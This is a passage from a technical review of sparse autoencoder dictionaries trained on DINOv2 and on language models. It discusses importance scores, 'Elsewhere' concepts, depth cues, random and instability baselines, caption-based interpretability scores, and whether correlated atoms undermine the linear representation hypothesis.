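|---|---|
| Network | DINOv2-B with four registers |
| Images | 1.4 million from ImageNet, with augmentation |
| Activations per image | 261, with 768 numbers each |
| Centroids | 128,000 |
| Atoms | 32,000 |
| Active atoms per token | 8 on average |
| Encoder | One layer with BatchTopK |
| Training | 50 passes through the data |
| R² | Above 88% |

One pass covers about 365 million tokens, so each of the 128,000 centroids represents about 2,900 tokens on average. The matrix S has 32,000 × 128,000 entries, or about 4.1 billion weights, compared with nearly 12 trillion if it used every token instead of the centroids.

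R² is the share of the variance explained, so an R² of 88% leaves 12% unexplained. Because variance is measured in squared distance, the error vector is still about 35% as long as a typical activation's distance from the average (the square root of 0.12 is about 0.35).

The error probably varies between tokens. In an earlier 16,000-atom archetypal dictionary for the same network, Fel, Lubana and colleagues found similar errors for all tokens except the class token, which had the largest. This matters for classification because the classifier relies heavily on the class token.

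That earlier dictionary also contained some very specific concepts. One atom was active on the shadows of dogs, and another on the edges of petals. A third was active on barbers but not on their customers, even though the two often appear close together. For rabbits, separate atoms covered the ears, face, body and paws. Fel, Lubana and colleagues picked these examples because they were striking, so they show what a dictionary can contain but not how many atoms are this easy to interpret.

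### Measuring which concepts a task uses

Nobody can inspect 32,000 atoms in detail, so Fel, Wang and colleagues ranked them by how much they contribute to a task. Their method uses the fact that both the linear probe and the decoder are linear. If each row of A is one token's activation and each row of W holds a probe's weights for one output, such as "rabbit", the probe computes

Y = AWᵀ

Replacing the activations with their rebuilt versions, A ≈ ZD, gives

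Y ≈ (ZD)Wᵀ = Z(DWᵀ)

The product DWᵀ has one row per atom and one column per output. Each entry measures how far an atom's direction agrees with the probe's direction for that output, and so how much one unit of the atom raises the output. Averaging over all tokens then gives

E(Y) ≈ E(Z)DWᵀ

where E stands for the average. The average output is a sum with one term for each atom, and that term is the atom's importance:

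importance of atom i = (average of zᵢ) × (dᵢ · w)

Suppose an atom for rabbit ears is rarely active, so its average activity is 0.02, and its alignment with the rabbit output is 5. Its importance is 0.10. An atom for grass with an average activity of 0.3 and an alignment of 0.1 has an importance of only 0.03.

For a linear probe, several standard ways of attributing an output to its inputs reduce to this score, and Fel and others had earlier proved it optimal under common criteria. The proof concerns the probe, so the score does not show how DINOv2 itself computes anything. The score also ignores any part of an activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, because that part affects the probe but belongs to no atom. Because the score uses averages, an atom that is equally active in every image can rank highly even though it does not help distinguish a rabbit from a fox.

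Fel, Wang and colleagues applied the score to three tasks: naming the object in ImageNet photographs, segmentation (assigning each part of an image to a category) and estimating the distance to each part of a scene. According to the conference version of their study, the segmentation data came from ADE20K and the depth data from NYU Depth. Classification used a wide range of atoms, while segmentation and depth estimation used smaller groups, often with little overlap. The researchers think this is probably because classification has more independent outputs.

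### Concepts that are active everywhere except on the object

For many ImageNet classes, the most important atoms included ones for the object and its parts, along with an unexpected one that was active on most of the image but not on the object. Fel, Wang and colleagues call this kind of atom an "Elsewhere" concept. In their published examples (rabbits, foxes and cats), such an atom is among the class's three most important.

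An atom of this kind resembles a background detector, but a detector for grass would stay active if the rabbit were removed from the picture. To test this, Fel, Wang and colleagues used RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records what happens. For each explanation, they ran the network and the encoder on about 8,000 masked copies. The importance of a location is the atom's average activity over the copies where that location was visible. The atom was inactive when the animal was gone, and the animal was the most important region even though the atom was active in other places.

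Attention passes information between tokens, so a patch can carry information about an animal it does not show. The classifier can use this information because it reads the class token together with the average of all patch tokens, in which evidence from a background patch counts as much as evidence from the rabbit's face. Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest that spreading the evidence makes the model more robust when something hides part of the object, but they did not test this.

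They interpret the concept as a kind of negation, meaning that the object exists but not in this patch. The conference version is more cautious and says the atom may only reflect evidence about the object spread over the rest of the image. The masking test cannot distinguish these interpretations, because both predict that the atom's activity depends on the animal.

The dictionary itself might also produce the gap on the object. Suppose attention gives every patch the information that the image contains a rabbit. The atoms for rabbit ears and rabbit fur are averages of activations from rabbits, so they already include this information. Adding the Elsewhere atom to a rabbit patch would count the information twice, so the encoder would learn to leave the atom out, even though the network represents the same information there. One could test this by projecting the original activations onto the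 Elsewhere atom. If the projections are as large on the rabbit as on the background, the gap comes from how the dictionary divides up the activation and not from a negation in DINOv2.

On any of these readings, Elsewhere concepts make heatmaps harder to interpret. Researchers usually show what an atom represents by colouring the patches where it is active, so readers assume the concept concerns those patches. For an Elsewhere concept, the map would highlight the grass around a rabbit, and someone checking the classifier for bias might conclude that it recognises rabbits by their surroundings. Finding out what makes an atom active requires changing the image, as in the masking test, which shows that this atom's activity depends on the rabbit.

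### Borders and depth

The 50 most important atoms for segmentation were all active in a narrow band along the outlines of objects, including animal ears, the edges of towers and the spines of sea urchins. The abstract of the conference version states that segmentation relies exclusively on boundary detectors. That goes further than this evidence, because 50 atoms are less than 0.2% of the dictionary and a segmentation probe also has to label the inside of each object. A stronger test would remove the border atoms from the activations and measure whether accuracy falls at the edges, inside the objects or both.

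Depth is harder to explain, because a single photograph contains no direct measurement of distance. People estimate it from cues such as converging lines, shading and changes in texture. To find out whether DINOv2 uses similar cues, Fel, Wang and colleagues took the 100 atoms most important for depth and changed the images in five ways:

- a local median blur, which suppresses shadows
- a blur of the whole image, which removes fine detail
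- a high-pass filter, which keeps sharp changes and brings out geometric patterns
- a soft edge enhancement, which preserves contours
- a geometric warp, which distorts perspective

They recorded how each atom's activity changed under each manipulation, then placed atoms with similar responses close together on a two-dimensional map. Three clusters appeared. Atoms in the first were sensitive to warping and high-pass filtering, and their images contained converging lines and other signs of perspective. Atoms in the second reacted mainly to the median blur and were active on cast shadows and gradual changes in light. Atoms in the third reacted to both kinds of blur and marked places where fine texture meets a smooth or out-of-focus area.

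These manipulations give better evidence than example images alone because they were chosen to affect different cues, but they do not fully separate them. The median blur affects both shadows and texture, so telling those two families apart depends partly on the other blur and on a person's judgement of the images. Many atoms also responded to a mixture of cues, and Fel, Wang and colleagues write in their summary for general readers that most of the depth concepts are mixed and only some are strongly selective.

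The three families also got their names after the clustering. *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with depth cues similar to those people use and provides a benchmark that tests large vision models for them. Applying such tests to single atoms would show whether a "shadow" atom still responds to shadows in images chosen without using that atom.

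## Whether a working dictionary is evidence for the hypothesis

The dictionary that Fel and colleagues trained on DINOv2 explains more than 88% of the variance with about eight atoms per token, and some of its atoms respond to things a person can name. To conclude from this that DINOv2 stores its concepts as sparse sums of directions, we have to assume that activations organised in some other way would not allow such a good sparse fit, that an autoencoder with a good fit has found the directions the network uses, and that atoms look meaningful because they match those directions. Researchers have tested these assumptions, mostly on language models, and each has failed in at least some cases.

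### What the training rule guarantees in advance

Sparse codes alone are not evidence about the network. With BatchTopK, researchers choose the average number of active atoms before training, so the codes would have about eight non-zero entries per token on any data, even noise. Lee and colleagues criticize existing methods in their work on quasi-orthogonality for enforcing sparsity "with little justification".

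The reconstruction error at a given sparsity is more informative, but a large dictionary can fit data of many shapes well. Suppose the activations lie on a circle, as the days of the week do in some language models. A dictionary of 36 atoms, one every 10 degrees, would explain 99.7% of the variance with a single active atom per point. Each atom would respond to a narrow range of similar inputs and would probably look meaningful. Yet the 36 directions would be arbitrary, because turning them all by 5 degrees would give an equally good dictionary. The problem would be visible only in the angles between atoms, since neighbouring atoms would have a cosine of 0.98.

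A good fit rules out the possibility that activations are pure noise. If they were noise in 768 dimensions, the best eight of 32,000 random atoms would capture only about 15% of the variance, so a figure of 88% shows that DINOv2's activations have a great deal of structure. The comparison somewhat favors the dictionary, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and this alone makes them easier to fit. Activations that formed clusters or lay on curved surfaces would also be easier to fit than noise.

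### Each encoder finds the shapes it assumes

An autoencoder's design also limits which concepts it can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines which shapes of concept each design can pick out. Three of its four authors, including Fel and Lubana, also worked on the DINOv2 dictionary.

The last step of an encoder can be described as a projection, which moves the list of scores to the nearest list in a permitted set. For ReLU, the permitted set contains all lists without negative numbers. For TopK, it contains all lists with no negative numbers and at most k non-zero entries. The permitted set determines the region of activation space in which an atom can be active, and an atom can represent a concept cleanly only if this region matches the concept's shape.

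A ReLU atom is active wherever its score is positive, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. If the activations of three concepts cluster around −3, 1 and 3 on a line, any ReLU atom that is active for the middle cluster is also active for at least one of the outer two. JumpReLU has the same limitation. TopK keeps only the highest-scoring atoms, so the region where each atom is active can have a more flexible shape, but TopK atoms mainly distinguish concepts by angle, and every input gets the same number of atoms.

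To test this, Hindupur and colleagues generated clusters of points in two dimensions, with each cluster standing for a concept. They used the F1 score to measure how well a single atom identified a cluster. The score is 1 if the atom is active on all of the cluster's points and no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms scored 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never above 0.5 for one that no straight line could. TopK did somewhat poorly on both.

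A second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which filled from 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the number of dimensions the cluster filled. The ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders did better because they could use more atoms for the more complex clusters. This second weakness matters less for the large DINOv2 dictionary, which uses BatchTopK.

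Hindupur and colleagues also built SpaDE, an autoencoder designed to avoid both problems. It scores an activation by its distance from a set of learned points and converts the distances into non-negative weights that sum to one. SpaDE identified both kinds of cluster perfectly in the first test and adapted to the number of dimensions in the second. It also had the best single atoms for parts of speech in small transformers trained on an artificial language.

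The test on a real vision model used DINOv2-B with registers and about 1,500 images from each of ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE's atoms again matched single classes best, with perfect scores for four of the ten, including "French horn" and "gas pump". But each dictionary had only 200 atoms for 768-dimensional activations, so none was overcomplete. The test shows that the choice of encoder affects which concepts appear, but it is weak evidence about dictionaries with tens of thousands of atoms.

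These results make a working dictionary weaker evidence for the hypothesis, and a failed one weaker evidence against it. An ordinary sparse autoencoder assumes that everything it describes is a sum of directions, so it is no surprise that it finds directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) calls this assumption implicit in the method. A concept can also correspond to a direction but overlap too much with others for a flat boundary to isolate it, so a ReLU autoencoder could miss concepts even in a network for which the hypothesis is true.

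### Good reconstruction without the right directions

The most direct way to test whether a dictionary that fits well has found the right atoms is to train it on activations built from known directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and summed about 20 of them to make each artificial activation. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of atoms and the correct average sparsity.

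When all directions were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a hierarchical variant called Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had an atom with a cosine above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some directions were far more common than others, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

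BatchTopK's failure on the artificial task is relevant to DINOv2, but that task was considerably harder. For directions of strength 1, the typical interference on a readout is about 0.45 with 20 active directions in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.10 with eight in 768 dimensions. The three unsuccessful autoencoders also left about a third of the variance unexplained, compared with 12% for DINOv2. The experiment shows that an autoencoder can fit moderately well even when almost all its atoms are wrong, but it does not show how often this happens in real vision models.

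The true directions in real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some parts were frozen or nearly frozen during training. They used two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In one version, the atoms stayed fixed at random directions. In another, each atom could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In a third, the encoder weights were random and fixed, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the atoms.

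The table gives results for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 atoms, 160 of them active per token. The probing score is how accurately a single atom detects a concept such as positive sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing the code alters one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
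|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms kept near random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Atoms fixed at random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also had a language model describe each atom from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to predict which other passages would activate the atom. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained version and 88% for the version with atoms near random directions.

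Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the restricted versions match the trained one is too strong. The trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The rule that atoms stay near their starting points is also looser than it sounds. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any direction that training favours, while two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the possible cosine with a favoured direction from 0.6 to about 0.3, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Trained atoms therefore do better than nearly random ones, but by much less than one would expect if high scores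 required the right directions.

Their only evidence from vision is a small comparison on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They looked at the images that activated atoms from trained and random autoencoders at four layers. Some atoms from the trained autoencoders had clearer themes at two layers, but many at the other two were ambiguous. They give no scores, so it is hard to tell how large the difference is.

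### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the network instead of the autoencoder. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, and trained TopK autoencoders on the activations of both the trained and randomized networks.

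In many settings, the autoencoders reconstructed both kinds of activations about equally well, and descriptions of their atoms predicted the atoms' activity about equally well. In a control, the trained network received a new random vector for each occurrence of a word, and the descriptions then predicted activity hardly better than guessing. The method therefore requires some regularity in the input but not a trained network.

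The atoms did differ between the random and trained networks, but the usual scores did not reflect this. In the random networks, most atoms responded to one word or a few, at every layer. In the trained networks, atoms in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. However, Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

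These results suggest that the linear representation hypothesis is, in one sense, too easy to satisfy, though they do not refute it. A language model first replaces each word with a fixed vector, so a dictionary with one atom per word is a sparse description of its input. Random layers may preserve some of that structure, so the activations of an untrained network could satisfy the definition without representing any learned concepts.

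Images have no fixed vocabulary, so the result may not carry over to DINOv2. But Olshausen and Field showed in the 1990s that sparse dictionaries can describe patches of natural images well, so even an untrained vision transformer might preserve some of the sparse structure in its input. Training the same kind of autoencoder on DINOv2 with random weights would show how much of the 88% comes from learning.

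### Different runs, different atoms

If a network had one true set of directions and autoencoder training reliably found it, two training runs would produce the same atoms. To test this, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted an atom as shared if its encoder weights and its direction were both most similar to those of the same atom in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

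In a dictionary of about 33,000 atoms for a feedforward block of Pythia-160M, 42% of the atoms met this standard. The share was 30% in a dictionary of 131,000 atoms for a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in a typical run had no counterpart in any other run. Larger dictionaries and more active atoms per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty had more overlap between runs than those with TopK.

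Shared atoms were easier to interpret on average, but some unshared atoms also had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Yet its similarity to its partner in the other run was only 0.10. An atom can therefore look meaningful without being part of any unique list of the network's concepts. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations.

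Ordinary autoencoders are also unstable on DINOv2, with a stability score of 0.54, although the archetypal method largely fixes this. The score is an average cosine similarity, so it is not directly comparable to the 42% and 30% above.

Disagreement between runs has several possible causes. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that training on a random fraction of the data eventually gives the same atoms as training on all of it if four conditions hold:

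- Both runs minimise the same objective.
- There are enough data for the measured loss to approach the true average.
- Training comes close to the lowest possible loss.
- The best dictionary is unique, apart from the order of its atoms.

If the atoms still disagree even with a great deal of data, at least one condition has failed. Only the last condition depends on how the network arranges its concepts. It could fail, for example, because different runs approximate the same curved structure with different directions. The third condition can easily fail even if the hypothesis is true, because the loss has many local minima.

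Their experiments on language models also show that the atoms need much more training data to converge than the reconstruction does. They compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B came very close to the reference's reconstruction quality, but only 29% of its atoms closely matched the reference's. With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was only modestly worse, but just 2% of the atoms matched.

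### Scoring visual atoms with captions

Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether the usual measures predict how easily people can interpret the atoms of a vision model. Their interpretability score measures how well a short description predicts where in an image an atom is active. Earlier work used such scores for language models, where the explainer can read the text directly.

For images, they divided each picture into a 4 × 4 grid and had the vision-language model LLaVA 1.5 caption the textures, shapes and colours in each square. They then found the ten images on which an atom was most active. For five of these, they gave Google's language model Gemma the captions and the atom's activity in each square, on a scale from 0 to 10, and had it write a sentence about what the most active squares had in common. Gemma then used this sentence to predict the activity in the other five images and in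 five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity over these 160 squares.

For one atom, Gemma's sentence described green vegetation such as leaves and grass, and its predictions correlated at 0.76 with the atom's real activity. In one configuration, the average score was 0.35. Shuffling the captions lowered it to −0.01, so the score depends on the content of the captions.

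They applied it to all 27 combinations of three vision networks, three image collections and three kinds of autoencoder. The networks were a small DINOv2 with 384 numbers per activation, a standard vision transformer (ViT), and SigLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and texts. The images came from CUB-200 (birds), a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and Caltech101 (various objects). Every dictionary had 12,288 atoms, and they scored the 200 that were most active on average.

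One autoencoder used ReLU with an L1 penalty, another used TopK, and the third used matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the atom that best fits the part of the activation still unexplained. The table averages the nine published results for each.

| Autoencoder | Share of atoms active | Variance explained | Coherence | Monosemanticity | Caption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 50% | 96% | 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
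| TopK | 20% | 94% | 0.93 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 95% | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

The three kinds reconstruct about equally well, but their caption scores differ by a factor of four. In the published figures for all 27 configurations, the caption score has a correlation of 0.22 with the variance explained, −0.18 with the share of active atoms, −0.16 with coherence, and −0.33 with monosemanticity, which is supposed to measure whether an atom responds to similar images. With so few configurations, none of these correlations differs clearly from zero. Reconstruction quality was therefore a poor predictor of whether captions could explain the atoms.

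Among the properties in the definition, the share of active atoms and coherence were the most strongly correlated, at −0.91. Sparser codes came with less orthogonal dictionaries, whereas the linear representation hypothesis calls for both sparse codes and near-orthogonal atoms. Chiaburu and colleagues present this as a conflict with the hypothesis, but most of the correlation comes from the ReLU autoencoders, whose dictionaries look almost untrained. For each network, the coherence of these dictionaries is identical to four decimal places across all three image collections, at 0.3146 for DINOv2 and 0.2111 for the other two. A set of 12,288 random directions should have a coherence of about 0.29 in 384 dimensions and 0.21 in 768. The atoms are also about as far from the nearest real activation as random directions would be.

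The most likely explanation is that the atoms stayed close to their random starting directions. An autoencoder with about 6,000 atoms active at once can reconstruct activations of 384 or 768 numbers without learning good atoms. If so, the most orthogonal dictionaries in the study have low coherence by chance and are in effect an accidental random baseline for vision, which got a higher caption score than TopK.

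The monosemanticity score is also flawed because it penalises rare concepts. It adds up the similarity of all pairs of images, weighted by the atom's activity on both, and divides by the total number of pairs. An atom that is fully active on 1% of the images and inactive on the rest can therefore score at most about 0.0001, even if those images are identical. This penalty may explain why the average score falls as the codes become sparser.

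To check the caption score against human judgement, Chiaburu and colleagues asked people to do Gemma's task for two atoms, one for tree branches and one for water. They kept the answers of 16 of the 21 participants. People tended to predict an atom's activity well on the same images as Gemma did, with a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Gemma scored 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, while people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Both atoms had unusually clear meanings, since the average score for that configuration was 0.35. The study supports the score for concepts that are easy to describe, but two high-scoring atoms are not enough to show whether people find low-scoring ones harder to understand.

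Some low scores may come from the captions. A caption of a close-up square doesn't mention where the square is in the picture, so an atom for the left side of an image would score badly even if its meaning were obvious. The same is true of Elsewhere concepts, because a caption for a patch of grass doesn't mention the rabbit next to it. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that captions lose visual information and that a low score therefore doesn't have to mean an atom is hard to interpret.

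### How defenders can reply

The success of linear probes on DINOv2 supports only the readout claim. Fel and colleagues also used the dictionary to split each probe's output into contributions from single atoms, but any dictionary that reconstructs the activations, even a random one, allows such a split. Their finding that the top atoms for segmentation all follow the outlines of objects is better evidence, because the algebra of the split doesn't guarantee it. A comparison with the top atoms from a random dictionary would make this evidence stronger.

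The plausibility test by Fel, Lubana and colleagues is more demanding, because the atoms have to match a classifier's directions, which the autoencoder never saw. On the vision transformer, the relaxed archetypal method scored 0.50, whereas the best of 32,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would reach only about 0.15, so chance does not explain the match. Some of it is probably due to building the atoms from averages of real activations, which already point partly towards the class directions.

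Another reply is that a dictionary can be useful even if the hypothesis is only roughly true. Paulo and Belrose take this view, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. A researcher can use an atom to find a possible bias, then confirm it by changing the images, even if the atom isn't one of the network's true units. This is a good reason to use dictionaries, but anyone who relies on it can no longer claim that a dictionary's success supports the hypothesis.

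The most serious reply is that the failures come from training, not from the representation. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, for example, the activations really were sparse sums of directions, yet most autoencoders missed those directions. Unstable atoms may also matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that such atoms contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and lie in small subspaces that recur between runs. Two runs may therefore recover the same representation and differ only in the axes used to describe it.

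If a network can satisfy the hypothesis and still yield a bad dictionary, or violate it and yield a good fit, then neither result is strong evidence without a baseline. BatchTopK fixes how many atoms are active on average, so it is more useful to look at properties it leaves open, such as the angles between atoms and whether a few atoms are active on almost every token.

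## Directions that are correlated rather than near-orthogonal

Fel and colleagues measured the angles between the 32,000 atoms of their DINOv2 dictionary and found that the atoms are less close to orthogonal than random directions. This could be a property of DINOv2 or a by-product of the autoencoder, and the published measurements only partly distinguish the two.

### Cosines, singular values and Hoyer scores

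If each row of D is an atom of length one, DDᵀ contains the cosine between every pair of atoms. Fel and colleagues compared the distribution of these cosines with those of two artificial dictionaries of the same size. One consisted of random vectors with 768 normally distributed entries, rescaled to length one. The other approximated a Grassmannian frame, the arrangement with the lowest possible coherence. No formula gives such a frame for 32,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, so they adapted an iterative algorithm to run on a graphics processor. After six hours it reached a coherence of 0.066, above the Welch bound of 0.036 but well below the roughly 0.22 typical of random directions.

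Most cosines in the learned dictionary are still close to zero, but the central peak is flatter and the tails are heavier, so more pairs have large positive or negative cosines. Some pairs are almost exact opposites, so the coherence must be close to 1, and the dictionary does not strictly meet the definition for any small ε. However, a single pair of duplicate atoms would have the same effect, so the whole distribution is more informative than the coherence. Fel and colleagues describe a mostly near-orthogonal dictionary with small, tight clusters. They say these clusters contain "a non-negligible fraction" of the atoms but give no more precise figure.

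The dictionary's singular values measure how evenly the atoms cover the space. There are 768 of them, one for each of a set of perpendicular axes. The first axis is the one along which the sum of the atoms' squared components is largest, the second has the largest sum of any axis perpendicular to the first, and so on. Each singular value is the square root of the sum along its axis. The fur, grass and water atoms from the first example are evenly spaced in the plane, so both of their singular values are 1.22. The atoms (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) all point mostly along the first axis, so their singular values are 1.51 and 0.85.

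For 32,000 atoms of length one, a perfectly even spread would make every singular value about 6.5, and random directions give values between roughly 5.5 and 7.5. The learned dictionary's singular values fall off much more sharply, so its atoms are concentrated in some directions and nearly absent from others. This finding is not independent of the cosines between atoms. The squared cosines in DDᵀ add up to the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values, so an uneven spectrum makes the cosines larger on average.

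A third measurement, the Hoyer score, concerns individual neurons:

Hoyer score = (√768 − ℓ₁/ℓ₂) / (√768 − 1)

Here ℓ₁ is the sum of the absolute values of an atom's entries, and ℓ₂ is the atom's length. The score is 1 for an atom that lies on a single neuron and 0 for one with entries of equal size on all 768 neurons. An atom spread equally over 77 neurons would score 0.71, and random vectors score about 0.2. The DINOv2 atoms score slightly higher than random vectors and far below 1. Rotating the whole dictionary would change the Hoyer scores but leave the cosines between atoms unchanged, so the score does not measure near-orthogonality.

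### White shirts and black shirts

Fel and colleagues give three pairs of nearly opposite atoms: white and black shirts, vertical and horizontal lines, and a person on the left and on the right. They suggest that DINOv2 sometimes encodes opposed meanings as the two ends of one axis. They also warn that anyone who uses cosines to filter or search data could mistake the two ends for unrelated concepts.

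It is less clear what these pairs mean for the hypothesis. The introduction to the conference version describes them as compatible with linear sparse coding, but the abstract lists them among the patterns that cast doubt on it. The definition rules them out, yet if white and black shirts really share an axis, the representation is about as linear as possible.

The autoencoder would produce pairs of opposite atoms even from a perfectly linear feature. Suppose the network stores the brightness of a shirt along a direction s, with positive coefficients for white and negative ones for black. Because codes have no negative entries, the dictionary needs one atom at s to reconstruct the activation for a white shirt and another at −s for a black shirt. The cosine between these atoms is −1.

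The opposite pairs in the published DINOv2 examples look more like signed axes than like those in the small network of Elhage and colleagues, which put two unrelated features in opposite directions because they rarely occurred together. But three examples don't show how common either kind is. A simple check would be to treat every pair with a cosine below, say, −0.9 as one signed atom and recompute the distribution of cosines. That would remove the extreme negative tail but leave the positive tail, so opposite pairs cannot account for the clusters of atoms that point the same way.

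### Atoms that serve the same task

Some of the clustering is by task. Fel and colleagues took the 100 most important atoms for each of classification, segmentation and depth estimation, and found that the atoms in each group were more aligned with one another than atoms in general. Each group's spectrum also fell off much faster than those of random groups from the dictionary, especially for segmentation and depth, so each group occupies only a few dimensions.

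Fel and colleagues then plotted the top 500 atoms for each task on the two axes along which the atoms vary most. The classification atoms were widely scattered, the segmentation atoms formed an arc, and the depth atoms formed two clumps. A random set of 500 atoms showed no pattern. They suggest that the two clumps may reflect the families of depth cues, although their experiment with altered images had found three families.

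Part of the alignment comes from how the atoms are selected, which doesn't affect the random groups. Atoms get a higher importance score when they align with the probe's direction, so the top-ranked atoms all point partly in that direction, and therefore partly in each other's. In a dictionary of random directions, this effect would be tiny. The 100 atoms that best match a given direction would have an average cosine of about 0.11 with it, and only about 0.01 with one another. The effect could be much larger in a dictionary whose atoms are unevenly spread, because the best matches could come mostly from the crowded directions. Ranking the atoms in the DINOv2 dictionary against randomly chosen probe directions would measure how much alignment the selection produces on its own.

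### Whether similar atoms are active together

Correlated atoms do little harm if they are rarely active on the same token, because only active atoms interfere with a readout. One might also expect atoms that are often active together to point in similar directions. To test this, Fel and colleagues computed ZᵀZ, whose entry for two atoms is the product of their coefficients summed over all tokens, and compared it with DDᵀ, the table of cosines between atoms.

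The correlation between co-activation and the cosines was 0.28, so co-activation accounts for only 8% of the variation in the cosines. On a two-dimensional map of the dictionary, links between the atoms with the highest co-activation formed a tangle of long connections rather than local groups.

The spectrum of ZᵀZ also falls off smoothly, without gaps, so it shows no sign of separate groups. In the fuller version of their study, Fel and colleagues find that it falls off more slowly than the spectrum of a random table with the same sparsity, but faster than that of a table with the real entries shuffled. They conclude that co-activation has some structure but no clear clusters.

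A footnote in both versions warns that even the weak positive link may be "an intrinsic property of linear reconstructive methods". The argument multiplies each entry of ZᵀZ by the matching entry of DDᵀ and adds everything up:

sum over all i and j of (ZᵀZ)ᵢⱼ × (DDᵀ)ᵢⱼ = trace(DᵀZᵀZD) ≈ trace(AᵀA)

The trace is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. The last term is the total squared length of the activations, which is always positive, so any dictionary that reconstructs the activations well must have a positive sum.

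The squared length of a reconstructed activation is a sum over pairs of active atoms, including each atom paired with itself. Suppose two unit-length atoms are active on a token, each with strength 1. The squared length is 2.4 if their cosine is 0.2 and 1.6 if it is −0.2. The self-pairings contribute 2 in both cases, so a positive total doesn't guarantee that different atoms active on the same token have a positive cosine. Sparsity even works against this, since adding a near-copy of an atom already in use does little to improve the reconstruction.

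Li and colleagues found clear evidence in the language model Gemma-2-2B that atoms that are active together tend to have similar directions. They grouped about 16,000 atoms by how often they were active in the same block of 256 tokens, and again by cosine similarity. The two groupings agreed 954 standard deviations better than chance. That figure measures how certain the link is rather than how strong it is, and a correlation of 0.28 over hundreds of millions of pairs would also be highly significant. The longer window also makes a link easier to find, because even if only one of two similar atoms is active on a given token, the other can be active elsewhere in the same block.

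### The network or the autoencoder

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from coherent dictionaries. Fel and colleagues take theirs as a sign that DINOv2 departs from the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues, in their work on quasi-orthogonality, attribute the coherence to the autoencoders. They argue that the activation space can hold near-orthogonal directions, so a dictionary without them is unreliable. But a network doesn't have to use near-orthogonal directions just because its activation space can hold them, and the angles between a dictionary's directions can reflect how the dictionary was trained as well as the network.

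The archetypal method may influence the cosines because it builds every atom from averages of real activations, so the atoms share whatever the activations have in common. If all activations shared an offset from zero half as long as their typical distance from the mean, two otherwise orthogonal atoms would have a cosine of 0.2. A large offset is unlikely, however, because the line between two opposite atoms passes through zero, so zero must lie inside the hull of the activations or very close to it. Most of the cosines are also near zero, whereas a large offset would shift them upwards.

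Uneven variance is harder to rule out as an explanation for the heavy tails. If the activations filled only 100 of the 768 dimensions, random directions within those 100 would typically have a cosine of 0.1 instead of 0.036, and the largest cosine among 512 million pairs would be about 0.55. The tails would then be heavier than those of the random baseline even if the concept directions were random within those 100 dimensions.

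Training the dictionary with squared error can add to the unevenness. Errors along high-variance directions contribute most to the loss, so training places more atoms there. Fel and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the sharp decay of the singular values. They also speculate that the learned rescaling in the last layer normalisation stretches the activations along some axes. The unevenness would then come from the network, but it would be weak evidence of how the network arranges concepts.

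Li and colleagues found that, in Gemma-2-2B, the spectrum of the dictionary atoms fell off significantly more steeply than that of the activations. This suggests that a dictionary does more than reproduce the variance of its data, but the difference could come from either the training objective or the network's concepts.

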